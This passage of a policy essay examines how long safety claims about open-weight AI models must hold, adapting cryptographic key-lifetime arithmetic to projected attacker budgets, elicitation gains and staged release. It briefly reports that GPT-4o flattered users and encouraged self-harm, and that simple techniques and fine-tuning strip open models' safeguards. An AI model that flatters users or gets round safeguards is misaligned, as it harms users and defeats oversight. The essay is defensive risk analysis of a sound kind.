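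It would be unwise to count on the weights becoming unusable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the fact that providers can't change or withdraw open weights as a benefit, and attackers benefit from this too. The weights are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison. When people abandon old models, it is mostly because they have found better ones.

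### The overtaking argument

Someone who thinks a short lifetime is enough could argue as follows:

1. Open-weight models improve quickly.
2. A newer open model can therefore soon do anything an attacker could extract from an older one.
3. From then on, the older model adds no marginal risk.
4. An inability claim has to hold only while the model adds marginal risk, so it has to hold only for months.

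There is good evidence that open models improve quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data.

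Some measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, since public test questions can end up in training data. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for models released up to June 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. It isn't clear that the general gap is closing, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of only three months.

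The overtaking argument depends instead on the time between one open model and a better open one, which has recently been even shorter. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026. GLM-5.1 passed it on 7 April with 149.9, and Kimi K2.6 passed both on 20 April with 151.6, although these differences are within the margin of error. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 led the open models in June, Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and GLM-5.3 was ahead by September.

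### When a newer model is not a substitute

A model can be better overall without being better at the task an attacker cares about. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025, five points below an open Qwen model released 11 days earlier. But in OpenAI's tests, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b did slightly better in biology than leading open models, and Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities.

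Kimi K3 is a clearer example. According to Raschka, it was only 95 days behind the closed frontier in general ability when its weights were released. But a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it significantly below the latest closed models in cybersecurity. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack, which AISI describes as having 32 steps, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the gap. That would make sense if the stronger models refused to demonstrate such skills.

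Future developers might deliberately leave dangerous skills out of their models. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they can be, and other developers adopt the method, an old, unfiltered model could remain an attacker's best choice for years. Its inability claim would then have to hold for longer.

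A stronger successor may also stay closed. Meta, which used to publish the weights of its leading models, offered Muse Spark only through its own service in April 2026, and Alibaba had done the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus a week earlier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have speculated since January 2025 that Beijing will force a more closed system. Open-weight releases have continued, but Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. A lifetime based on overtaking therefore depends partly on predicting what other companies and governments will do.

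Some versions of the argument count closed models as alternatives too. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with help from Z.ai, recommend lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. But an attacker gets a closed model with its safeguards in place. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but their result fits what AISI found when it tested other open models.

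Tse and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes fine-tune away a hosted closed model's safeguards, though the provider may notice and ban them. An open model that is six months behind may therefore be the most useful one an attacker can get, and a fair estimate of marginal risk would compare it with what attackers can obtain in practice.

### Small increases that add up

Suppose each new open model raises the expected harm from misuse by 3 percent over what the previous ones made possible. Its developer could reasonably call that negligible. After 24 such releases, the expected harm would have doubled, though no single developer had done anything that looked reckless. And if five developers are about to release equally dangerous models, each can excuse its own release by saying that withholding it would change nothing because of the other four.

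Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can compound, and recommend that developers periodically review whether these increases have changed the appropriate threshold for release. This review would be easier if developers compared each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on 1 January 2026, as well as with last month's release. Agreeing on a baseline is hard, and Zhang notes that results can be misleading without a shared one.

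For a single release, it can be true that a developer is responsible only for its own contribution and that holding back alone would achieve little. But this doesn't justify assuming from the start that somebody else will release the capability, because the same reasoning would let every developer plan for a short lifetime.

### Time for defenders to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread. Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, so controls would have to cover more and more people and machines. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

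Toner proposes making the most of the "adaptation buffer", the period between when people can clearly foresee a capability attackers will have and when it is widely available. Earlier forecasts and limited delays to open releases can both lengthen it. For example, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings.

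The buffer is the time defenders have, which may be less than they need. Toner admits this and mentions that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. An inability claim would then have failed, and the buffer would end without anybody releasing a new model. This seems to be the best reason to set the claim's lifetime by how long defenders need. Another open model might make the claim irrelevant sooner, but the developer can't know that on release day, so it is safer to plan for the full period and accept that it might end early.

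Open models may also help defenders finish sooner. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can adapt these models and run them on their own machines, without depending on a few closed providers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

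Both can be right, depending on what is slowing the defenders down. A model that finds flaws in code helps a software company directly, but it does much less for a hospital that can't afford to replace its equipment.

Planning for a longer lifetime also has a drawback, because developers who had to support every claim for decades would probably withhold some harmless and useful models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, even though his company competes with them.

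### Two cases

The table applies this to a model released in January 2027. It assumes that closed models have just acquired the capability in question and that the developer claims nobody can extract it from the open weights. The overtaking times come from the measured lags, but the defence times are illustrative assumptions.

| Capability | Another open model may offer it after | Defences may be ready after | Lifetime to plan for |
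|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a browser that updates often | 4 to 7 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| Breaking into hospital systems that rarely update | 4 to 7 months | 3 years | 3 years |
| Helping a novice make a known pathogen | 4 to 10 months, or much later if others filter or withhold | 10 years | 10 years |

In cybersecurity, an inability claim that holds for a year might be enough for well-maintained software. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself, and gave trusted defenders early access. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders in the wider programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.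 In August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which also has strong exploit-building abilities, so defenders had a head start of between four and five months.

That was long enough to fix many old flaws, but attackers can also use each new fix to find the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. To close this "patch gap", Mozilla would have to ship each fix sooner after publishing it, or publish it later, because fixing more bugs will not close it. The year in the table should therefore be the year by which software makers will have changed how they release fixes, which may take longer than clearing the backlog of old flaws.

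Biology is harder because nobody can send people an update that makes them immune. Toner's suggested defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Stockpiles might take a year or two to build, but broad vaccines need research, trials and factories, and could take much longer than ten years. Instructions for making a pathogen also stay useful after an attacker copies them out of the model, whereas an exploit usually becomes worthless once everyone installs the fix.

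Overtaking may already be close in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help someone make biological weapons. By June 2026, according to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. This doesn't show that GLM-5.2 can help make a weapon, because overall ability is a poor guide to any one skill. The American companies had also only failed to rule out the danger, not confirmed it.

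If an unrestricted model with that ability appears in 2027, earlier releases will no longer add risk, but attackers will have the capability for perhaps nine years before society has the defences. If all developers filter their data well and their claims hold, no such model will appear, and each claim will have to last the full ten years. A developer that prepares for only one year because it expects to be overtaken makes its own model more likely to be the one that ends the buffer.

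## What would a projected attacker budget look like?

Once a developer has chosen how long an inability claim must hold, they can use the cryptographers' arithmetic to convert an attacker's budget at the end of that period into its release-day equivalent. The calculation is simple, but one of its main inputs is a guess, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Attackers and their budgets

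ECRYPT sorted attackers by budget. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues sort them by skill and computing power and give no sums of money. Zhang's taxonomy rates attackers on technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. It gives sums for its money tiers, based largely on what past attacks cost. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making sarin.

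The table pairs the two schemes. The pairing is only a rough guess, since someone with little money can be very skilled.

| Attacker | What they can do with released weights | Possible budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | run ready-made tools and published tricks for getting past refusals | under $1,000 |
| Skilled developer | fine-tune or edit the model on one machine with public tools | $1,000 to $50,000 |
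| Professional team | fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Well-resourced actor | match the developer's own team in expertise, data and computing | over $1 million |

These classes are less separate than ECRYPT's because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. For the general public, the relevant budget is therefore that of the richest attacker willing to publish. An intelligence agency would probably keep its version private, but hobbyists and small companies already publish modified models.

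A budget in dollars also leaves out expertise, equipment and time. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with less than $1,000, a university laboratory and several months. Another is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million who want results within a week. A projection in dollars would rank the criminals far higher, although the researcher may be more dangerous in biology.

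A starting budget of $10,000 is reasonable for a capable individual. It matches a class of attacker that Zhang takes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute: one person skilled in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The match is loose because RAND was considering the theft of model weights. Zhang also quotes how twelve developers describe attackers in their safety policies. Only the start-up Magic names a sum, $1 million of computing over three months.

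### The formula

Let B₀ be the attacker's budget on release day and T the number of years the claim must hold. Three doubling times, all in years, describe what changes in the meantime. A dollar buys twice as much computing every p years, better elicitation halves the cost of a given result every e years, and attackers' spending doubles every b years. Then

effective budget after T years = B₀ × 2^(T(1/p + 1/e + 1/b))

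This is Lenstra and Verheul's formula with e in place of their rate for better factoring methods. Each fraction is a number of doublings per year, and the exponent is the total number of doublings, which a cryptographer would call bits.

Suppose B₀ is $10,000, p is 2, e is 1 and b is 10. Over five years, computing becomes 5.7 times cheaper, elicitation becomes 32 times more efficient and budgets grow 1.4 times larger. Together, these changes amount to eight doublings, or a factor of 256, which raises the attacker's effective budget to $2.56 million. If elicitation doubles in efficiency every eight months instead, the factor is about 1,450 and the effective budget is $14.5 million.

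A developer can also use the formula to calculate how many years a test covers. Suppose a $1 million test fails to extract the capability. That is 100 times the attacker's starting budget, or 6.6 doublings, so at 1.6 doublings a year the test covers about 4.2 years.

A projected budget depends heavily on which attacker the developer has in mind. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget when they tested gpt-oss. If OpenAI spent $1 million (the paper does not give the actual cost), the test would cover 4.2 years against someone with $10,000, but no time against someone who already had $1 million on release day. If that richer attacker published the modified model, the person with $10,000 would not have to wait either.

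### Putting in measured rates

Epoch AI measured p at 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3), which can replace the assumed 2 years. An older Epoch AI study found 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs available at any given time. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others the same as in the first example.

| Change to the example | Factor after 5 years | Effective budget | Years covered by a $1 million test |
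|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | $2.56 million | 4.2 |
| Computing doubles every 1.4 years | 540 | $5.4 million | 3.7 |
| Computing doubles every 1.7 years | 350 | $3.5 million | 3.9 |
| Computing doubles every 2.95 years | 150 | $1.5 million | 4.6 |
| Elicitation doubles every 8 months | 1,450 | $14.5 million | 3.2 |
| Elicitation doubles every 2 years | 45 | $450,000 | 6.0 |
| Elicitation does not improve | 8 | $80,000 | 11.1 |
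| Spending doubles every 2 years | 1,020 | $10.2 million | 3.3 |

The uncertainty about computing hardly matters, because the period covered by the test changes by less than a year between the fastest and slowest rates. Elicitation matters far more, but there is no measured value to use for it. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues listed the rate at which elicitation techniques improve as a subject for future research, and said that knowing it would help developers decide how large a safety buffer they need.

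The ten-year doubling time for spending is based on US economic growth including inflation, while Epoch AI's 1.7-year doubling time is adjusted for inflation, so using both counts some inflation twice. Epoch AI's unadjusted figure is 45 percent growth a year, or a doubling every 1.9 years, which lowers the effective budget from $3.5 million to $2.9 million. A larger problem is that spending on the misuse of AI may have little to do with the size of the economy. If criminals start making money from modified models, their budgets could double much faster than every ten years.

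When a claim has to hold for a long time, the formula gives a test budget larger than any developer would spend. At the rates in the first example, a claim that has to hold for ten years, as one about pathogens might, requires a $655 million test. So for biology, the formula mostly shows that trying to outspend the future attacker won't work.

### Do the gains multiply?

If computing is the only cost of an attack, the savings from cheaper computing and better elicitation multiply. For example, if a new elicitation technique needs half as many GPU-hours and each GPU-hour costs half as much, the attack costs a quarter as much.

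But computing is often only a small part of the cost. Suppose a $10,000 attack consists of $1,000 for computing and $9,000 for expert help and training data. After five years at p = 2, the computing costs $177 and the whole attack costs $9,177, a saving of 8 percent rather than the 82 percent given by the formula. A more careful projection would use a separate rate for each part of the cost.

Gains from separate elicitation techniques can also overlap, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is much lower than the product of the individual gains. One of their examples is AlphaCode, a programming model whose developers added six techniques in sequence. The billion-parameter version went from solving 6.7 percent of problems to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2 percent. Three of the six additions slightly lowered the score. A projection that assumed all six techniques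 would help as much as the best two would have been far too high.

Both problems make the formula overstate the attacker's progress, which is the safer direction for an error.

### What more money buys

The formula also works only if results keep improving with spending, so that a developer who spends 100 times as much on a test learns what a much better-equipped attacker could do.

Models often perform better when given more compute to work on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that letting models generate more text substantially raised their scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and other fields, and that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. A test at one small budget can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. More attempts also helped AlphaCode, whose 300-million-parameter version did better with a million attempts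 per problem than its 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand.

In other cases, spending more achieves almost nothing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that had run out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Raising the token limit still made a negligible difference. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores.

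The kind of task may explain some of this. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as agents built on DeepSeek's models. The BOTS v1 result compares different models, so it is weak evidence about how extra spending affects any one of them, but it suggests that on some tasks an attacker would gain more from a better model than from a longer run.

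Repeated attempts are the simplest thing for an attacker to buy. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) explains that they help only if the attacker can recognise success and can start again after a failure. Recognising success is easy in hacking because the break-in either works or doesn't, but a login page may prevent further attempts by locking the account after a few failures. Recognising success is much harder in biology, where a novice with a hundred different answers to a laboratory question may not know which one is right.

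Even where attempts are unlimited, the returns diminish. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the share of problems solved after k attempts roughly follows exp(−c × k^(−d)), where c and d are positive numbers that depend on the model and the task. For example, if d is 0.3, a model that solves 30 percent of problems at the first attempt would solve 55 percent within ten attempts, 74 percent within a hundred and 86 percent within a thousand, so each tenfold increase in spending would add less than the one before.

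The flatter the curve, the more a modest improvement in technique raises an attacker's effective budget. If a new technique let the same model solve 86 percent at the first attempt, matching it with the old technique would take a thousand times as much money. Finding that extra spending no longer helps therefore gives a developer limited reassurance, because a better technique could still achieve what more money would not.

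### Methods that nobody has yet

The weakest assumption is that spending more today can make up for not having methods invented later. A $2.56 million test in 2027 is meant to represent an attacker who has about $10,000 in 2032, but the testers can't use the methods that attacker will have.

Davidson and colleagues note that their compute-equivalent gain stops being meaningful when a technique lets a model do something that no model could do without it, such as running code or browsing the web. No amount of money would have been enough without the technique, so the effective budget in the formula would be infinite.

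Progress can also come in jumps that a doubling time does not describe. *Bench the Weights* (2026) tested 19 AI models on 42 problems that require an agent to change a neural network's behaviour by editing its weights directly. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, solved 29 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, solved 73 percent. In August, an attacker would have had to find and hire a human specialist for such work. Each model had only two runs, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether this skill helps anyone extract a dangerous capability, but the results show how quickly a tool that attackers might want can go from useless to fairly good.

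A developer can reduce the problem by testing with methods that the public doesn't have yet. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, using its most effective internal training techniques. If a developer's private methods are a year ahead of public ones, a $1 million test covers 4.8 years instead of 4.2 at the rates in the first example. The developer could also use its unreleased models to generate the training examples, since examples from stronger models have made such a difference when training old weights.

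Another option is to put the margin in the score instead of the budget. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10 percent of the time, and set the warning threshold at passing half the tasks. A model that narrowly fails such a test is still some way from being reliably dangerous. This approach doesn't require anyone to estimate the cost of future methods, but somebody still has to decide how far below the danger level to set the threshold.

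### The attacker's other options

An attacker won't pay more to extract a capability from old weights than it would cost to get it elsewhere. So for any given year, the developer has to plan for the attacker's budget or the price of the cheapest alternative, whichever is smaller. The developer then converts that sum into release-day terms with p and e.

Suppose the cheapest alternative costs $1 million on release day and its price falls fivefold every year, the slower end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found for the price of a given benchmark score. After about 2.7 years, the alternative costs $12,000, which the attacker in the example can afford by then. An attack that costs $12,000 at that point would have cost about $210,000 on release day. From then on, the alternative gets cheaper faster than the attack, so the required test budget falls, reaching about $58,000 after five years.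 A $210,000 test would therefore be enough for any lifetime, whereas without the alternative, a $1 million test would cover only 4.2 years.

Developers should be suspicious of this result because it is so convenient for them. The price of a dangerous capability falls as fast as the price of a general benchmark score only if newer models have that capability and attackers can access it. Otherwise, the cheapest alternative may be a human expert, whose fees do not fall fivefold every year.

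It seems safer to count only alternatives that exist on release day and to assume their prices stay the same. The $1 million alternative then makes no difference in the example, because the attacker's budget is only about $14,000 after five years. But an attacker with $5 million would spend at most $1 million on the weights before turning to the alternative, so the developer has to plan for only $1 million.

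### Trying the projection on older models

The rate for elicitation is currently a guess, but researchers can test it by rerunning old attacks with current methods and seeing how far off the formula was. Forecasters call this backtesting, which means checking a prediction method against a period whose outcome they already know.

Suppose a model was released two years ago and attacked at the time on a $10,000 budget. Researchers spend $10,000 again with today's tools and get a better score. They then return to the release-day methods and raise spending until they match that score. If this takes $320,000, the attack has become 32 times cheaper, which is five doublings. The formula predicted three, one from computing and two from elicitation. (Spending is equal by design, so b drops out.) If computing did provide one doubling, elicitation provided the other four, so its efficiency has doubled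 every six months instead of every year.

A developer can then use the size of the error to set the margin. If a projection is two doublings too low after two years and the faster rate continues, it will be five doublings too low after five years. In the first example, the effective budget would rise from $2.56 million to $82 million, and the $1 million test would cover 2.6 years instead of 4.2. With results from several models, the developer could set the margin to cover, say, nine out of ten of the errors found.

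Lenstra and Verheul's comparisons with DES machines suggest how large such errors can be even in a well-understood case. Their projection was 0.8 doublings too low for Wiener's design and 4.6 doublings too high for the machine that EFF built.

Researchers could start with the experiment by Wei and colleagues, who gave themselves eight hours on an H100 chip to improve a hacking agent built on the programming version of Qwen2.5-32B. That much computing would cost $19 to $36 at recent rental prices. Within this limit, they could give the agent more attempts or longer runs, have it revise its own prompts and workflow, or train it on its own successful solutions. Its score on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point. The weights and code are public, so anyone can repeat the experiment with newer methods. Keeping the eight-hour limit would isolate the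 gain from better elicitation, while spending the same number of dollars would also include the gain from cheaper computing.

The repeat should report results both with and without help from stronger models. Wei and colleagues did not allow such help because they wanted to know what the agent could do by itself, but a real attacker would use it. The test set is also small, with 36 exercises from a high-school competition. If today's methods solve all of them, the experiment will give only a minimum for the rate.

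Backtests can make progress look slower than it was. Researchers who rerun the methods of 2024 know which ones worked and may choose better settings than anyone would have chosen then, which makes the old methods look stronger. A developer can avoid this by recording the whole attack on release day, including the failed attempts, the cost and the scores at several budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting scores across a range of computing budgets for other reasons, but those scores would also make later backtests much easier.

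Ten models from the same year wouldn't give ten independent results, because the same new technique may have improved all of them. A margin based on two quiet years would be too small for a year like 2025, when long reasoning examples suddenly made old weights much better at mathematics. Backtests should include periods with known jumps, and a developer with only a few results should probably plan for the worst of them rather than the average.

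## What can be done when a forecast fails?

Even a projection with a carefully tested margin can turn out too low. The damage then depends on whether anyone can still replace the protection, so cryptographers treat signatures and secrets differently.

### Signatures and secrets

Suppose two companies sign a contract in 2027 with a key that someone learns to break in 2035. Anyone with the new method can then forge a contract and date it 2027, so the old signature no longer proves anything. If the companies see the break coming, they can sign the same file again in 2033 with a stronger key and have a trusted third party record the date. This shows that the contract existed while the old signature was still secure. ECRYPT II suggests both renewing signatures in this way and signing with two different algorithms from the start, accepting the document only if both signatures are valid.

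There is no similar remedy for a secret. ECRYPT II states that once confidentiality is lost, "it is gone forever". Encrypting a file again does not protect the copies an eavesdropper already has.

ECRYPT II distinguishes two ways of spending money on security. A "fail-safe" approach spends most of the money on making a break unlikely. A "safe-fail" approach accepts that some breaks will happen and spends more on detecting and recovering from them. The safe-fail approach can work for signatures, but confidentiality usually needs the fail-safe one.

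### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker who expects a cipher to break can record encrypted traffic today, store it cheaply and wait. Cryptographers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It is a main reason for replacing RSA and elliptic curves before anyone has built a large quantum computer.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be how many years the data must stay secret, y how many it will take to move to a new system, and z how many until someone can break the old one. If x + y > z, the owner is too late, because the last data encrypted under the old system will still be sensitive when that system can be broken.

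Suppose a clinic starts replacing its encryption in January 2027 and needs four years to finish. It keeps encrypting new records with the old cipher until the end of 2030, and each record must stay secret for ten years, so x + y is 14 years.

| Years until the break (z) | Date of the break | Records exposed if an eavesdropper has copies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | January 2042 | none |
| 12 | January 2039 | those from 2029 and 2030 |
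| 8 | January 2035 | those from 2025 to 2030 |

If the break comes after 12 years, the clinic can still protect every record by finishing the replacement within two years instead of four. If it comes after eight years, x alone exceeds z, and even an immediate switch would not protect the records from 2025 and 2026, because the eavesdropper already has them.

The clinic can estimate x and y, and can often reduce y by spending more. It has to guess z, and the weaknesses announced in December 2026 probably led many people to guess a shorter z, but didn't show how much shorter it should be.

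### Published weights as captured ciphertext

Published weights are more like the eavesdropper's stored records than the clinic's live system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could remove the model's page but not the copies people had already downloaded.

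Nobody can migrate the copies, so y drops out of Mosca's inequality. The remaining terms to compare are x, the number of years an inability claim must hold, and z, the number of years until an attacker can afford to extract the capability. At the illustrative rates used earlier, if a $1 million test fails to extract the capability, z is at least 4.2 years for an attacker with $10,000. That covers the one year assumed for browsers and the three years for hospital systems, but not the ten years for help with a known pathogen.

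A developer can also be wrong about z within a few months. Z.ai reports in the *GLM-5.3* model card that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was already public in June, and all the improvement came from further training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

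Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights and Z.ai's data, methods and computing power could presumably have made a similar model. The model card doesn't say how much the training cost, so it isn't evidence that a small attacker could have afforded it. But a claim in June that nobody could train GLM-5.2 to this level would have been proved wrong by August.

The comparison with captured ciphertext is too pessimistic in one respect. A secret is lost as soon as the attacker reads it, but someone who extracts a dangerous capability still has to use it to cause harm, and other people can try to stop them. Software makers can fix flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. The developer therefore needs to design the weights so that their protections don't fail, while everyone else can prepare to limit the harm if they do.

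The comparison is too optimistic in another respect, because an eavesdropper must have recorded the traffic as it passed, but a newcomer can download a model after its inability claim has failed. The page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in one month and listed 37 compressed versions that others had made.

### What release frameworks do about later attackers

Tse and colleagues deal with later attackers mainly through a safety margin. They want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract with fine-tuning, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed model. They don't say how much lower, or how many years of progress the margin should cover, so two developers could follow this advice and choose very different margins.

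They also recommend repeating tests after a material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release method. Most of these are changes the developer makes. The list omits the passage of time and better attacks that others invent, so a model that its developer does not change could go untested for years.

Tse and colleagues say that if a developer reclassifies a published model into the "red zone" of unacceptable risk, mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". It then depends mainly on the sites that host models and the companies that build on them, which can check users' identities and watch for abuse. Tse and colleagues admit that restrictions on use are often lost when people upload modified versions.

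Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model may do in real use, because elicitation techniques keep improving. It commits to reassessing its tests as needed but sets no date. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls the framework a "living document", which is a promise to revise the rules rather than to retest a particular model. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking.

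According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps these reports and has rules for outside review. The October 2024 version required a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those improvements.

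The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to calling for a projection. Companies that follow its safety chapter include a margin for capabilities that tests missed and for gains after the assessment, and they review their own frameworks at least once a year. Tse and colleagues note that, under the code, someone who changes a model substantially can become the provider responsible for it. That may help with careless companies, but it won't deter an attacker who ignores the law.

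None of these provisions requires a developer to say until what year a claim about a particular model should hold. Regular reviews are also more useful for closed models than for open-weight models, because a company that finds a problem in a closed model can change it for every user.

### Staged release

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. After the security partners' early tests, Z.ai widened access, including through its own online service, and then published the full weights. Z.ai helped write the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

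The process took two weeks, from 14 to 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

Until 28 August, Z.ai could have changed the model or cancelled the release. According to Axios, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights afterwards. Two weeks may be enough to find problems that testers already know how to look for, but it is too short to show how elicitation will improve.

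A longer delay would achieve more. The hospital systems, for example, need three years to prepare. If an attacker starts with $10,000 and gains 1.6 doublings a year, the developer needs a test of about $280,000 to cover all three years. The developer could instead offer the model only through its own service for the first year, while the hospitals prepare, and repeat the test just before publishing the weights. A $92,000 test would then cover the remaining two years. The drawback is that during the first year nobody outside the company could inspect the weights or run the model on private data without sending that data to the company.

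Casper and colleagues discuss ways to publish only part of a model. A developer could keep some of its layers (successive stages of calculation) on a company server and withdraw them if something went wrong. Splitting the model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could also publish the model in an encrypted form that works only on inputs the company has encrypted. Current methods for this encryption can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

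### Expiry dates and repeated tests

Cryptographers already set end dates for keys, as NIST does when it retires a level of protection. ECRYPT II cites advice from the IETF, an Internet standards body, to use a 512-bit RSA signature key for no more than an hour, a 640-bit key for four days and a 1024-bit key for a year. These lifetimes include a hundredfold margin. An attack on the 512-bit key, for example, should take about five days. The European standards body ETSI approved a set of signature key lengths only for 2001 to 2005, after which they were due for a new evaluation.

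A user whose key expires can make a new one, but every copy of a model keeps working as before after the claim about it expires. The expiry date can still change how people treat the model. In 2032, for example, a hosting site or a government could no longer rely on a test from 2027 as evidence that the model was harmless. The developer would also have to state publicly how long the claim should hold, and outsiders could later check whether it had.

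An expiry date only gives users information, so it takes nothing away from them. If the law required hosting sites to delete models when their claims expired, researchers would lose versions they need to reproduce earlier work, while attackers would keep their copies.

Someone has to repeat the attack with current methods before the claim expires to find out whether it should be extended. Because the weights are open, outsiders can run this test without the developer's permission, even if the company no longer exists. A major new technique should also trigger a test, because a yearly schedule would have been too slow to catch what further training did to the GLM-5.2 base model in about two months.

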